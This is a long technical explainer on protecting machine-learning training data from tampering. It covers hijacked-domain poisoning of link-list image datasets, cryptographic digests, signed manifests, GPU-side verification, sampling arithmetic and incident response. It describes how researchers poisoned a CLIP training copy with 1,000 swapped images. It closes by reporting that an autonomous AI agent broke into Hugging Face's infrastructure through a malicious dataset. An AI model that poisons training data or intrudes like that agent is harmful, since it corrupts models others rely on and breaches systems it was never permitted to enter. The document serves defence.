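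Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) give the closest later figures in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, for which they rewrote the captions of several public datasets. By 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million links from DataComp. They received a file from 76.1 per cent of them, and 2.9 per cent failed because the domain name didn't resolve. This differs from the 2022 test because a name can fail to resolve without having expired, and an expired name may not be for sale. But 2.9 per cent is almost 11 million links, so many domains are probably still available to buy. The 76.1 per cent counts every file received, whether or not it was the picture that DataComp's curators had seen.

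### Does anyone still download from the links?

A substituted picture reaches only people who download after the attacker takes over the domain. To count these downloaders, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each list and logged the requests for twelve months from August 2022. They answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, so nobody's dataset changed.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers, so the researchers counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it met three conditions: it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's pictures on their domains, it requested at least one of those pictures from each domain, and at least half of its requests there were for those pictures. This method misses anyone who splits a download across several internet addresses, so the true numbers are probably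 higher. The researchers counted at least 29 downloads a month of Conceptual Captions 3M and 10 of LAION-400M. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across all the datasets.

Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned replacement for LAION-5B, is also a list of links, with about 5.5 billion entries according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Hong and colleagues cite half a million downloads of the DataComp lists in October 2024. That figure comes from Hugging Face and counts downloads of the lists, so probably far fewer people went on to collect the images.

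### A simulated attack and a search for real ones

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether the attack would affect a model. They altered a copy of LAION-400M on their own machines and trained a version of CLIP on it, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. To target the label "apple", for instance, they found 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on cheap expired domains. They replaced them all with a single unrelated picture and, after training, checked whether the model classified that picture as an apple.

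The attack succeeded for six of ten target pictures. In a second test, the researchers paired harmless pictures with captions that the dataset's index had marked as unsafe. About 90 per cent of the targets then triggered Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Each target needed 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset.

The evidence comes from one training run, because retraining the model for each target would have cost too much. The attack was also crude. It used 1,000 copies of the same picture, and removing duplicates after the download would probably have exposed them, though an attacker could vary the copies.

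The researchers then looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. A reseller had bought it and was returning an advertisement in place of every picture. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They could have missed a small attack in a sample of that size, and the search did not cover later years.

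### Checking each image against a digest

The defence is to put a digest of every image in the table:

1. When the lab first downloads a picture, it hashes the file exactly as received and records the SHA-256 digest next to the link and caption.
2. The lab seals and signs the whole table, including the digests.
3. The company's download program hashes each file as it arrives.
4. The program discards any file whose digest doesn't match, and any file that has no digest in the table.

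When a signed list includes a digest of each picture, the signature protects the pictures as well as the list, because a domain's new owner can't make a different picture with the same digest. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a public log of these lists, which would expose a publisher who gives different lists to different people.

The publisher has to compute the digests when it collects the data, because a digest added later covers whatever the website is serving by then. LAION-400M's publisher didn't keep the original image files, so the digests it added in response to the paper presumably come from a later download. They can reveal changes made after that download, but an image replaced before it would match its digest.

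The company must hash the files before it processes them. CommonPool's download script, for example, blurs faces by default, and the digest of a blurred picture won't match the digest of the original.

In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend this defence. They say curators should attach a hash to all the raw data, and users should discard whatever fails the check. They also advise curators to download the data periodically, check anything that has changed, and remove it or flag it for review. Finally, they recommend that curators certify, as far as they can, that the dataset contained nothing malicious when they published it.

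Downloading the files repeatedly helps the curator find dead links and careless changes, but it is weak protection against a deliberate attack. An attacker who has taken over a linked domain can recognise the curator's computer by its internet address and send it the original picture, while sending other users a different one. A digest check on the user's own machine can still detect the change because it tests the file that the user received.

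### How much data the check discards

Carlini and colleagues still had the files from the first download of Conceptual Captions 3M in 2018, so they could measure what the check would cost. In 2023, they downloaded the same links again and compared the digests:

| Images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
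| Still online with a matching digest | 1.1 million | 33% |

The check therefore rejects 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online, or about 62 per cent. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the changes was an attack. Websites routinely recompress, resize or crop their images, or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes the digest.

With the check on, the company would lose 1.8 million images, nearly all of them harmless, mainly to keep out a few thousand that might be dangerous. In 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 of the dataset's images. The check may still be worthwhile, since 1,000 images were enough in the simulated attack, and it also removes advertisements and error pictures. But the loss of so many harmless images explains why people leave it off. The NSA guidance doesn't mention this loss.

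The rejected images aren't a random sample either. Sites that never alter their files probably differ from sites that process every upload, so the rejected two thirds may include most of the images of some subjects. The company should compare the captions of the accepted and rejected images before training.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when a picture is resized or compressed again. A simple kind shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than the average. The checking program accepts a downloaded picture if its fingerprint differs from the recorded one in only a few places. COYO-700M's publisher provides fingerprints of this type, and checking against them would recover many of the images that fail an exact digest check.

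Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image, which makes them useful but also insecure. An attacker can change a few pixels, check whether the fingerprint has moved closer to the target, and repeat until it matches. He can't do this with a cryptographic hash, which doesn't reveal how close he is to a match. The altered image can still contain what he wants the model to learn. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

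Perceptual hashes would stop the crude attack in the simulation, where the replacement had nothing to do with the original picture. The company can therefore reasonably use them to sort changed images by whether they resemble the originals, but it shouldn't accept an image on that evidence alone.

### Which datasets and download programs use digests

Before the researchers contacted the publishers, only two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had cryptographic digests of the images. Both are small collections of celebrity faces. Neither came with an official download program, and the researchers found that only one of the six most popular third-party programs for each dataset could check the digests. The FaceScrub program did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate script.

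Six datasets added SHA-256 digests after the disclosure: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The digests are optional for LAION-400M, which the researchers attribute to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one. The researchers also added a digest check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but users have to turn it on.

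Three lists published after the paper first appeared, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, still had no digests of their images. A reviewer objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and the researchers replied that this protection had been missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

A "hash" column doesn't necessarily mean that a list is protected, because only a digest of the image file can reveal a changed picture. LAION published a version of LAION-5B with a hash for each entry, but the hash covered only the text of the link and caption. The 2026 release by Oh and colleagues has one field for a SHA-1 digest of the link and another for a SHA-256 digest of the source. CommonPool's table includes an image hash, but users should check whether it is cryptographic or perceptual before relying on it. A quick test is to download an unchanged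 picture and compare its SHA-256 digest with the listed hash.

Many users check only that a link works. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which sampled 10,000 image-text pairs from a filtered successor to LAION-5B, tested links by asking each server whether the file was available, because so many had gone dead. *Theia*'s downloader is stricter. It saves each picture under a temporary name until the whole file has arrived, which keeps out partial downloads and error pages returned in place of images. Neither check would reject a complete, valid picture served by a domain's new owner. *Theia*'s downloader also replaces each dead link with one of 1.7 million reserve links, so two people who run it in different months can get different datasets of the same size.

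### Hosting, discarding or reviewing

Hosting copies of the images avoids the problem, because the publisher can then seal the image files. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset of about 12 million public-domain images whose publisher hosts all of them, partly because links would need constant monitoring and partly because link lists pass the cost of serving the images on to the original websites, which often belong to public institutions. If the publisher has to remove an image, it substitutes a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million.

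*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recommends a similar approach with CommonCatalog, a collection of openly licensed images that the publisher can legally store and distribute. Oh and colleagues count about 14.6 million images in their copy. This approach is the best choice where possible, but the cleaned LAION list is more than 350 times as long, and most of its images aren't openly licensed.

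A publisher can also use links that contain each file's digest. On IPFS, a file-sharing network, a file's address is derived from a digest of its contents, so a changed file gets a different address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of dog-waste photographs, is available on both IPFS and Hugging Face, and its makers encourage people to cite the digests in papers and scripts. A signed list of such addresses protects the images against undetected changes, though someone still has to store them and have the right to share them.

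If the publisher can't host the images, the company can discard every mismatch and train on the rest. This takes little effort and no judgement, and the company should lose fewer images if it downloads them soon after the list comes out. It makes sense for a list of billions of images, where a third may be enough. The company should then keep and seal its own copy, if the law allows, because each new download will probably lose more images.

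For a small or specialised dataset, dropping every changed image may lose too much data, so someone will have to review them. At five seconds each, reviewing all 1.8 million in Conceptual Captions 3M would take 2,500 hours. The company can shorten the work by combining the two tests that Carlini and colleagues used to search for real attacks. If pictures look like the originals and their domains haven't changed hands since the collection date, the company can check just a sample of them. If a picture fails either test, a person should review it or the company should drop it. This is a compromise, because someone who breaks into a website can pass both tests with a carefully altered picture, and a reviewer may miss the change too.

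The reviewer also has to compare each new picture with its caption, since a website may have put a photograph of a different sign at the same web address. The company then records a new digest for every accepted picture and signs the revised list under its own name. It keeps the original digests so that anyone can see which pictures the lab sealed and which the company accepted later.

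## Checking the data before and during training

When the road-sign company starts a training job, it already has a manifest, a signature and a signed statement of the current version. The job has to check these in the right order and check the same bytes it uses to train the model.

### The order of checks

1. Before the job starts, the company writes the lab's public key, the version it wants and the digest of that version's manifest into the job's configuration. All three come from a source that the storage administrator can't edit, such as a contract or a signed internal record.
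2. The job fetches the manifest and its signature, and checks both against the configuration.
3. It checks that the version is not older than the last one the company accepted, and that the lab hasn't withdrawn it.
4. It hashes the data files, compares them with the manifest, and stops if any file is missing or unlisted.
5. Only then does the loading code open the files.

If the job took the expected version from the same server as the data, the server's operator could name release 1 as the expected version and then deliver it. The slow hashing comes after the quick checks, and loading comes last because some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run harmful code as soon as a program loads them.

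In their 2025 guidance, NSA and its partners add that organisations should verify the database's certificate each time they access the database for a training run, so a single check at download isn't enough. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database to find out what has changed.

The guidance doesn't explain what the certificate has to cover. A certificate normally shows whose key made a signature, so a company that checks only the certificate could miss altered files. It should check the signature and the digests as well. The training job also has to stop automatically if a check fails. If the launch script only prints a warning, or treats a missing signature as a pass, an attacker can bypass the check by deleting the signature file.

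### The gap between check and use

Suppose the job starts hashing two terabytes of photographs at 9:00, finishes at 10:40 and then trains for three weeks. If an administrator changes a file at 11:00, the job has already checked it and will train on the new contents. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The company can reduce the risk by copying the data to storage that nobody can write to during the run and hashing the copy there.

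Linux's fs-verity feature closes most of the gap. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, a program can have the filesystem build a Merkle tree over a file, usually in blocks of 4,096 bytes, after which the file becomes read-only. Whenever the kernel (the core of the operating system) reads data from the disk, it checks them against the tree, and a program that asks for altered data gets an error. This catches changes even when malicious disk firmware returns the right bytes during an initial hash and different ones later. For large files, the tree adds less than 1 per cent to the storage.

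An administrator can still delete a protected file and replace it with another of the same name. The loader should therefore open the file, get its digest from the kernel, compare that with a signed list, and read from the file it already has open. Getting the digest takes the same short time for a file of any size, because the kernel has already stored it. This digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the company needs a separate signed list of these values.

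The feature also has practical limits. Its protection doesn't carry over to copies of a file or to files restored from a backup. It doesn't support direct reads, which bypass the operating system's cache, so a job built around them may slow down. It also can't protect the data from someone who controls the kernel.

If the company preprocesses the lab's files after checking them, for example by cropping JPEGs and saving the results to disk, the lab's manifest doesn't cover the new files. The NSA recommends storing resized, cropped or flipped data as new entries with a record of the changes, unless the changes are temporary. The company should hash the new arrays while they are still in memory, because if it writes them to disk first, it may hash a version that someone has already altered. It can then sign a new manifest that includes the digest of the lab's manifest.

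### Once, on every read or by sampling

Checking the whole dataset once is the simplest approach, and it detects any change made to a file before the job hashes it. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a large language model of about 8.6 gigabytes took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 50 minutes. Hashing is faster when the manifest lists many files, because several processors can hash different files at once.

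Checking each record as it loads avoids the wait and keeps altered records out of training. The loader needs a trusted digest for every record, which comes to 32 gigabytes for a billion records. If that is too much to keep in memory, the company can store each record's inclusion proof beside it, and the loader only has to keep the Merkle root in memory. Each proof would take 960 bytes, though, which is longer than many sentences, so short records should share a leaf.

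The loader also has to keep track of which records it has received. Otherwise, an attacker could send it the same genuine photograph a thousand times, and every copy would pass the check.

With spot checks, the company verifies only a random sample. This takes much less work but can miss changes if there are only a few. The table compares these approaches with a fourth, a running sum over the whole dataset, which Sentry uses.

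| Method | Wait before training | Detects one altered record? | Detects changes made during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash everything once | Long | Yes, before training | No |
| Check each record on every read | Almost none | Yes, before the model sees it | Yes, if the record is read again |
| Add each record to a running sum | Almost none | Yes, at the end of the pass | Yes, if the record is read again |
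| Spot-check a random sample | Short | Probably not | Only if the company repeats the check |

### Sentry

Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, hashes data after it reaches the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) training the model. Training uses the same copy, so anyone trying to change the data between the check and its use has very little time.

Gan and Ghodsi assume an attacker, possibly an insider, who can tamper with data anywhere before that point, whether in transit, on a compromised hub or on the user's own storage. But they trust the people who sign the data, the user who runs Sentry and the system that links keys to identities. Their threat model therefore excludes an administrator who can replace the Sentry program on the training machine and a provider who signs poisoned data. They suggest that GPUs with protected execution environments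 could reduce the need to trust the user's machine.

Shuffling makes the check harder. Suppose the company trains on three photographs from the lab, L1 to L3, and two of its own, C1 and C2. Each provider has signed a lattice hash, which is a sum of record hashes, for its own photographs. The loader mixes all five and delivers them in batches of two. Sentry sorts each batch by source and keeps a separate sum for each provider:

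| Batch | Records | Lab's sum | Company's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L3, C1 | h(L3) | h(C1) |
| 2 | C2, L1 | h(L3) + h(L1) | h(C1) + h(C2) |
| 3 | L2 | h(L3) + h(L1) + h(L2) | h(C1) + h(C2) |

The order of addition doesn't affect the total, so after the last batch each sum should equal the digest its provider signed. If someone has altered L3, only the lab's sum will be wrong. If someone has marked L3 as one of the company's photographs, both will be wrong.

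However, Sentry checks the signatures only after all the batches have passed through. If L3 is altered, the model will already have learned from it. The company should save a copy of the model before each pass and return to it if the check fails. This works well for image models that make dozens of passes over their data. Large language models often see most of their text only once, so the result would arrive at the end of training. The company could sign separate sums for, say, 100 parts of the dataset and shuffle only within each part, which would give it a result after every 1 per cent of the data.

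The loader must also deliver every record exactly once. Many training scripts drop an incomplete last batch, and the sum would then fail to match even though nobody had changed the data.

Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and about 40,000 text examples from HellaSwag, a language-understanding dataset. They divided each dataset among 16 simulated providers. Sentry ran on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The baseline followed Sigstore's approach of hashing on the main processor (CPU) and ran on a 64-core AMD chip.

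They report that authenticating datasets was up to 180 times faster than the baseline, but that figure covers only the "time critical phases". The whole data pipeline, which also loads and transforms the data, was up to 27 times faster for the images and up to 10 times faster for the text. Some of this gain probably came from also moving the other processing steps to the GPU.

The remaining overhead matters more to a company deciding whether to use the system. With batches of 32 records, authentication took 13 per cent of the pipeline's time for images and 5 per cent for text, compared with 41 and 76 per cent in the baseline. Authentication therefore makes the image pipeline take about 15 per cent longer (13/87). Checking the signatures of 128 providers added 128 milliseconds. Training may slow down less than the pipeline, because a GPU can often work on one batch while the next loads.

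Both datasets are tiny by current standards. As raw arrays, the CIFAR-10 training images take up only 154 megabytes. Sentry can work with direct transfers from storage to GPU memory, but in these tests the data went through the CPU's memory. It is therefore unclear how Sentry would perform on many terabytes of remote data.

The speedup also depends on the hash function. When Gan and Ghodsi hashed models on the same GPU, they measured a speedup of up to 269 times with SHA-3 but at most 30 times with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. A company that already uses SHA-256 on many CPU cores should expect a smaller improvement than the headline figure.

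### How many records to sample

Suppose someone has changed a fraction f of the records, and the company checks c records chosen at random. Each check misses the changes with probability 1 − f, so all c checks miss them with probability (1 − f)ᶜ. Therefore

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᶜ

For a 99 per cent chance of detection, (1 − f)ᶜ has to be 0.01, which gives

c = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − f)

If 1 per cent of the records have changed, c = 4.605 / 0.01005, or 459 records after rounding up. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 459 records are enough for both the lab's 400,000 photographs and a collection of a billion. But if only 0.01 per cent of the records have changed, the company has to check about 46,000.

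A few hundred altered records can be enough to poison a model, so suppose an attacker has changed 250 records at random places in a dataset of a billion. The formula above allows the same record to come up twice. If the company never checks a record twice, the chance that it misses all 250 is approximately

(1 − c / 1,000,000,000)²⁵⁰

This falls to 1 per cent when c is about 18 million, or 1.8 per cent of the dataset. The company may be able to afford that many checks, but it would need far more if the attacker could succeed with fewer changes. For a single altered record, it would have to check 990 million.

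The company might prefer to check whole files, because disks read them faster than scattered records. Suppose the billion records are in 10,000 files of 100,000 records each. If the 250 changes are scattered at random, checking about 183 files gives a 99 per cent chance of detection, and those files again contain about 18 million records. But if the attacker puts all 250 changes in one file, the chance of detection is the share of files checked. The company then has to check 9,900 of the 10,000 files to have a 99 per cent chance, so it might as well check them all.

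An attacker who knows that the company samples whole files will presumably concentrate the changes in a few of them. Sampling individual records removes that advantage, because 18 million random records are equally likely to include an altered one wherever the changes are. However, the sample would average about 1,800 records per file, so the company would still have to open nearly every file. It would also need a seal that covers individual records, such as a Merkle tree.

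The sample must be unpredictable too. If a script always checks the same 459 records, an administrator can read the script and alter other records. The company should choose a new sample for each check, after the data are in place.

### Testing remote storage without downloading it

A company that keeps sealed datasets with a storage provider for years may want to check that they are still there. Downloading everything to hash it would be expensive. If the company has the Merkle root, it can instead ask the provider for 459 random records and their inclusion proofs. For a dataset of a billion records, the proofs come to about 440 kilobytes, plus the records themselves.

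Two research groups found ways to avoid sending the records. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how an owner can verify that a server still has the original data. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a slightly different check, a proof of retrievability, which shows that the owner can recover the entire file.

In provable data possession, the owner divides the file into blocks and computes a tag for each one:

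Tᵢ = (h(Wᵢ) · g^bᵢ)^d mod N

Here bᵢ is block i read as one very large number, Wᵢ combines a secret value with the block's position, h is a hash function, g and N are public numbers, and d is a secret exponent. The server stores the file and the tags, and the owner keeps only the keys. A challenge has three steps:

1. The owner sends the server a short random key that determines which blocks to test, another that gives each of these blocks a random multiplier aᵢ, and the number g^s, where s is a fresh secret.
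2. The server multiplies the chosen blocks by their multipliers and adds the results to get a total M. It raises each tag to the same multiplier and multiplies the tags together to get T. It then returns T and a hash of (g^s)^M.
3. The owner uses the secret keys to remove d and the h(Wᵢ) values from T, which leaves g^M. The owner raises this to the power s, hashes it, and compares the result with the server's hash.

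The server can't compute a valid answer without the chosen blocks. The multipliers prevent it from storing sums of blocks instead of the blocks themselves.

In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the paper, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues give the example of a 4-gigabyte file with a million blocks. The tags add 128 megabytes on the server, and the owner stores about 3 kilobytes. If 1 per cent of the file is damaged, the owner has a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting it by testing 460 blocks. The challenge is 168 bytes and the answer is 148. In another variant, anyone can issue a challenge, which could be useful for a public dataset, but the messages are slightly larger than a block.

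In Juels and Kaliski's scheme, the owner hides random check blocks, called sentinels, in the file. The owner first adds redundant data with an error-correcting code, which can repair a limited amount of damage. The owner then encrypts the file, adds the sentinels and shuffles all the blocks so the server can't tell which ones are sentinels. To test the server, the owner names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values.

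Juels and Kaliski explain the method with two cases. If the server corrupts three random bits, the test will probably miss the damage, but the owner can repair it when retrieving the file. If the server corrupts 20 per cent of the file, the owner probably can't repair it. But each sentinel then has a one-in-five chance of revealing the damage, so checking a few hundred will almost certainly detect it.

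In Juels and Kaliski's example, a 2-gigabyte file grows by about 15 per cent, mostly because of the error-correcting code. The file contains a million sentinels, enough for 1,000 tests of 1,000 sentinels each. If the server has corrupted 0.5 per cent of the blocks, each test has at least a 71.3 per cent chance of detecting it, and the chance that 12 tests all miss it is less than one in a million. The simple formula for spot checks would give 99.3 per cent for one test. Their figure is lower because they allow for a server that sometimes still returns the right value for a corrupted block.

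The owner can use each sentinel only once, and the method works only for files that don't change. If the owner edits a few blocks, the server learns that they aren't sentinels and can damage them with little risk of discovery. In *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, Shacham and Waters later gave the first proof-of-retrievability schemes with full security proofs against arbitrary adversaries.

### Random loss and targeted edits

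These methods work best when a provider has lost a noticeable part of a file, for example because a disk failed or because it deleted rarely used data to save money. They are less suited to detecting a few deliberate edits, because they also rely on sampling. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that spot checks can't reliably detect damage to a very small part of a file, so they add error-correcting codes.

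Error correction only helps if the company uses it when it retrieves the data. In one of Ateniese and colleagues' designs, the server stores the original data in readable form, followed by encrypted redundant blocks, so ordinary reading is fast. But if a training job reads the original part without checking the tags or repairing the file, the model will be trained on any altered labels. Juels and Kaliski's encryption makes it hard for a server to pick out particular labels to change, but a dataset that everyone is supposed to read can't be stored only in that form.

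A dishonest provider can also keep the original for the tests and send the training job an altered copy. Juels and Kaliski concede that a server could answer every challenge correctly and still refuse to release the file. A successful test therefore shows that the provider has the data, but not that it will deliver the same data or that anyone has trained on them. The company can use these tests to monitor an archive between training runs, but it still has to check every record it retrieves against the seal.

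## What to do when a check fails

A failed check shows that the company's data differ from what the lab sealed, but not who changed them or why. Most mismatches have ordinary causes, so people usually download the files again and go back to work if the new copy passes. But the second download overwrites the evidence, and a mirror that sent altered photographs once may do so again when nobody checks.

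When a check fails, the training job should stop. Before repairing anything, someone should copy the failed files to storage where nobody can change them, along with the manifest, the signature, the download log and the version numbers of the programs involved. They should also run the check again on another computer, because faulty memory or a bug in the checking program can produce a mismatch in good data.

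### Accident or attack

| Ordinary cause | What the company sees | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial download | A file is shorter than the manifest says | Compare it with the beginning of a good copy |
| Changed line endings | A text file is longer or shorter by one byte per line | Convert the line endings back and hash the file again |
| Changed compression | The archive's digest is wrong | Unpack the archive and hash the files inside |
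| Re-encoding | The values look the same but the bytes differ | Compare canonical digests, or re-encode a good copy in the same way |
| Unsealed preprocessing step | The original files match but the training input doesn't | Run the step again with the old version of the software |
| Failing disk | A few files contain gibberish or long runs of zeros | Read the disk's error log and fetch those files from a backup |

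Line endings alone can make a check fail, because Windows programs traditionally end each line with two bytes and most other systems use one. Suppose the lab's label file has 400,000 lines and the company's copy is exactly 400,000 bytes too long. An engineer converts the line endings back, and the file's hash now matches the sealed digest, so the line endings were the only difference. If an attacker had also relabelled 200 signs, the converted file would still fail the check.

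The company should accept an ordinary explanation only after a test this strict. Some changes can't be undone, because a recompressed JPEG has lost detail for good. In that case, the engineer can recompress a good copy with the same program and settings and see whether the result is identical to the suspect file. (For images collected from web links, where harmless changes are routine, this is rarely practical.)

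A failing disk damages whatever is on the bad part and mostly produces gibberish, while an attacker usually picks particular records and leaves them readable. Suppose five records have changed, all of them stop signs, and stop signs make up 5 per cent of the dataset. If the damage were random, the chance that all five would be stop signs is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. A clumsy script that renames a label could produce the same pattern, though, so the company also needs to find out who or what wrote to the files. It should be especially suspicious if the manifest stored beside the data has new digests that match the altered files, since a disk fault can't do that.

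### Finding the altered records

If the lab built a Merkle tree, the company can find the altered records without fetching a second copy of the data:

1. The company builds a tree from its own copy and finds that its root differs from the signed one.
2. It asks the lab's server for the two digests below the signed root and checks that they hash to that root. A dishonest server therefore can't send it to the wrong place.
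3. It compares the two digests with its own. Where they match, everything below is unchanged.
4. Where they differ, it asks for the next two digests down and repeats the comparison until it reaches the leaves.

With eight records, of which r2 and r5 have changed, the comparison goes like this:

```
root differs
├── P0–3 differs
│   ├── P0–1 same
│   └── P2–3 differs
│       ├── L2 differs   <-- r2 has changed
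│       └── L3 same
└── P4–7 differs
    ├── P4–5 differs
    │   ├── L4 same
    │   └── L5 differs   <-- r5 has changed
    └── P6–7 same
```

The saving is small in this example because the company has compared 11 of the 15 digests. To find 200 altered records among 400,000, it would need at most 4,911 digests from the lab (157 kilobytes), compared with 12.8 megabytes for the full list of leaves. It would still have to hash its entire copy.

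Comparing records by position works badly if someone has inserted or removed a record, because every later record moves by one place and appears to have changed. The company should compare the record counts first. If the counts differ, it can match the records by identifier.

### Deciding which copy is right

The tree shows which records changed but not what they contained before, so the company needs another copy to repair them. As long as it trusts the lab's signature, the right copy is the one that matches the seal, even if nine others differ from it.

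Other copies matter more when the seal itself is in doubt, for instance because someone stole the signing key or because nobody sealed the data until last year. Trusting the version that most copies share can then mislead, because some copies may have been made from others. Suppose the company's copy and a mirror's copy label photograph 17 "speed limit 50", while a university's copy labels it "stop". If the company downloaded its copy from the mirror, the two should count as one source. The best evidence is a copy from before the suspected change, kept somewhere the suspected attacker couldn't reach, such as an offline backup at another institution. For photographs of road signs, someone can also check the label by looking at the picture.

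Sometimes the independent copies all agree and the lab's manifest is wrong, perhaps because a curator computed it before the final corrections. The lab should then publish a corrected manifest under a new version number. If it quietly replaced the old manifest, careful users couldn't distinguish the change from an attack.

### Models that have already learned from the data

Suppose the last full check passed on 3 March and the next one failed on 10 June. Every job that read the data between those dates may have used altered records. A spot check of 459 records that passed in April doesn't narrow the period much, because it would miss 200 changed records among 400,000 about four times out of five. Storage logs might date the change to 20 May, which would suggest that earlier jobs used unaltered data, but an administrator who altered the records could have altered the logs too. A saved result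 showing that a job checked all its data while loading them is better evidence.

The company then lists the models those jobs produced and anything derived from them, including versions fine-tuned for a special purpose, smaller models trained to imitate the originals, and labels that any of these models generated for other datasets. Until it decides what to do with them, it can put an older recogniser back into service.

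Testing may be enough if the company knows exactly which records changed and how. If 200 photographs arrived half empty, it can measure the model's accuracy on a trusted test set and probably keep the model. It is harder to show that deliberate relabelling did no harm. The attacker may have wanted the model to misread only stop signs with a particular sticker, which an ordinary test set won't contain. Engineers can look for a mark like this in the altered photographs, which is another reason to keep the bad copy, but they can't be sure they have found the right one. The company should therefore retrain the model if it helps to drive a car.

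Retraining from a copy of the model saved before the first altered record was used rarely saves much time if the data was shuffled. If 200 of 400,000 photographs have been altered, the first one appears after about 2,000 photographs on average, or half a per cent of the first pass. Going back is more useful when the altered data entered only a late stage of training.

### Returning to an earlier version on purpose

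Suppose release 4 of the road-sign dataset has a serious labelling error and the lab wants everyone to use release 3 again. If it simply serves release 3, clients with a version counter will refuse it. If the lab tells users to switch off that check, their clients will accept release 3, but a malicious mirror could also serve them release 1.

The lab should publish the old data as release 5:

```
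version:            5
previous manifest:  <digest of release 4's manifest>
data root:          <same Merkle root as release 3>
restores:           3
withdraws:          4
reason:             release 4 swapped the labels of 1,300 signs
```

Clients accept the new manifest because its version number, 5, is higher than 4, and the chain of manifests stays intact. A company that still has release 3 on disk needs to download only the new manifest, provided that the version number isn't part of the records' own digests.

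Before signing release 5, the lab should compare releases 3 and 4 to see what else restoring release 3 would undo. If release 4 also removed 60 photographs for legal reasons, a full restore would put them back, so release 5 has to leave them out and will need a new root.

A thief with the signing key could use the same method to reissue release 1 as "release 6". The lab can make this harder by requiring a second signature on any restoration, and a monitor of the public log can raise an alarm whenever an old root reappears under a new number. If the company wants to return to an earlier release before the lab has acted, it can approve only that release's exact digest for a limited time and leave its own stored version number unchanged.

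### Erasing records from a sealed dataset

A woman who appears in one of the photographs asks the lab to delete it, which is her legal right. The lab again publishes a higher-numbered version, states the reason, and marks the older versions as withdrawn. It then erases the photograph from its storage and backups and asks the mirrors to do the same.

The public log can't remove entries, but its entry for the old release can stay because it contains the seal, not the photographs. The lab can also keep the old tree usable for the remaining records. If it erases r5 from the eight-record dataset but keeps the leaf digest L5, anyone can still compute P4–5 from L4 and L5 and continue up to the old root, so an investigator can check the other seven records years later.

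If the lab keeps only digests, an administrator could delete 10,000 night photographs and claim that their subjects had objected. The lab should therefore sign each deletion notice and list the positions of the erased records in it, and an auditor should treat any other missing record as tampering. The notice doesn't need to describe the photographs or name their subjects.

### When a digest is itself personal data

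Nobody can turn a digest back into a photograph, but anyone who already has the photograph can hash it and find out whether it was in the dataset. That could be damaging if the dataset came from, say, an addiction clinic.

Short records are worse, because an outsider can guess them. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, and a computer that tries 100 million digests a second can test them all in 100 seconds. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information that someone could reasonably link back to a person is still personal data, so a duty to erase the record may extend to its digest. Even a Merkle root isn't entirely safe, because someone who has every record except one can guess the missing one until the root matches.

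The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the lab generates separately for each record and adds before hashing:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ record)

The lab stores the salt with the record so that an authorised checker can recompute the leaf. When the lab erases the record, it also erases the salt, so nobody without a copy of the salt can test guesses against the leaf. If the leaf had no salt, the lab might have to delete L5 as well, and then nobody could check r4 against the old root, because r4's inclusion proof begins with L5.

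A salt doesn't help if the lab also publishes a manifest with unsalted digests of the same files. The safest approach for personal data is to put only the root in the public log and keep the individual digests where the lab can delete them. The lab has to decide this before its first release because it can't remove log entries later.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, a break-in at the hub Hugging Face, rather than a failed check, gave users reason to ask whether their data had changed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure, starting with a malicious dataset that ran code on a computer that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. The company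 said it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications users host on the site).

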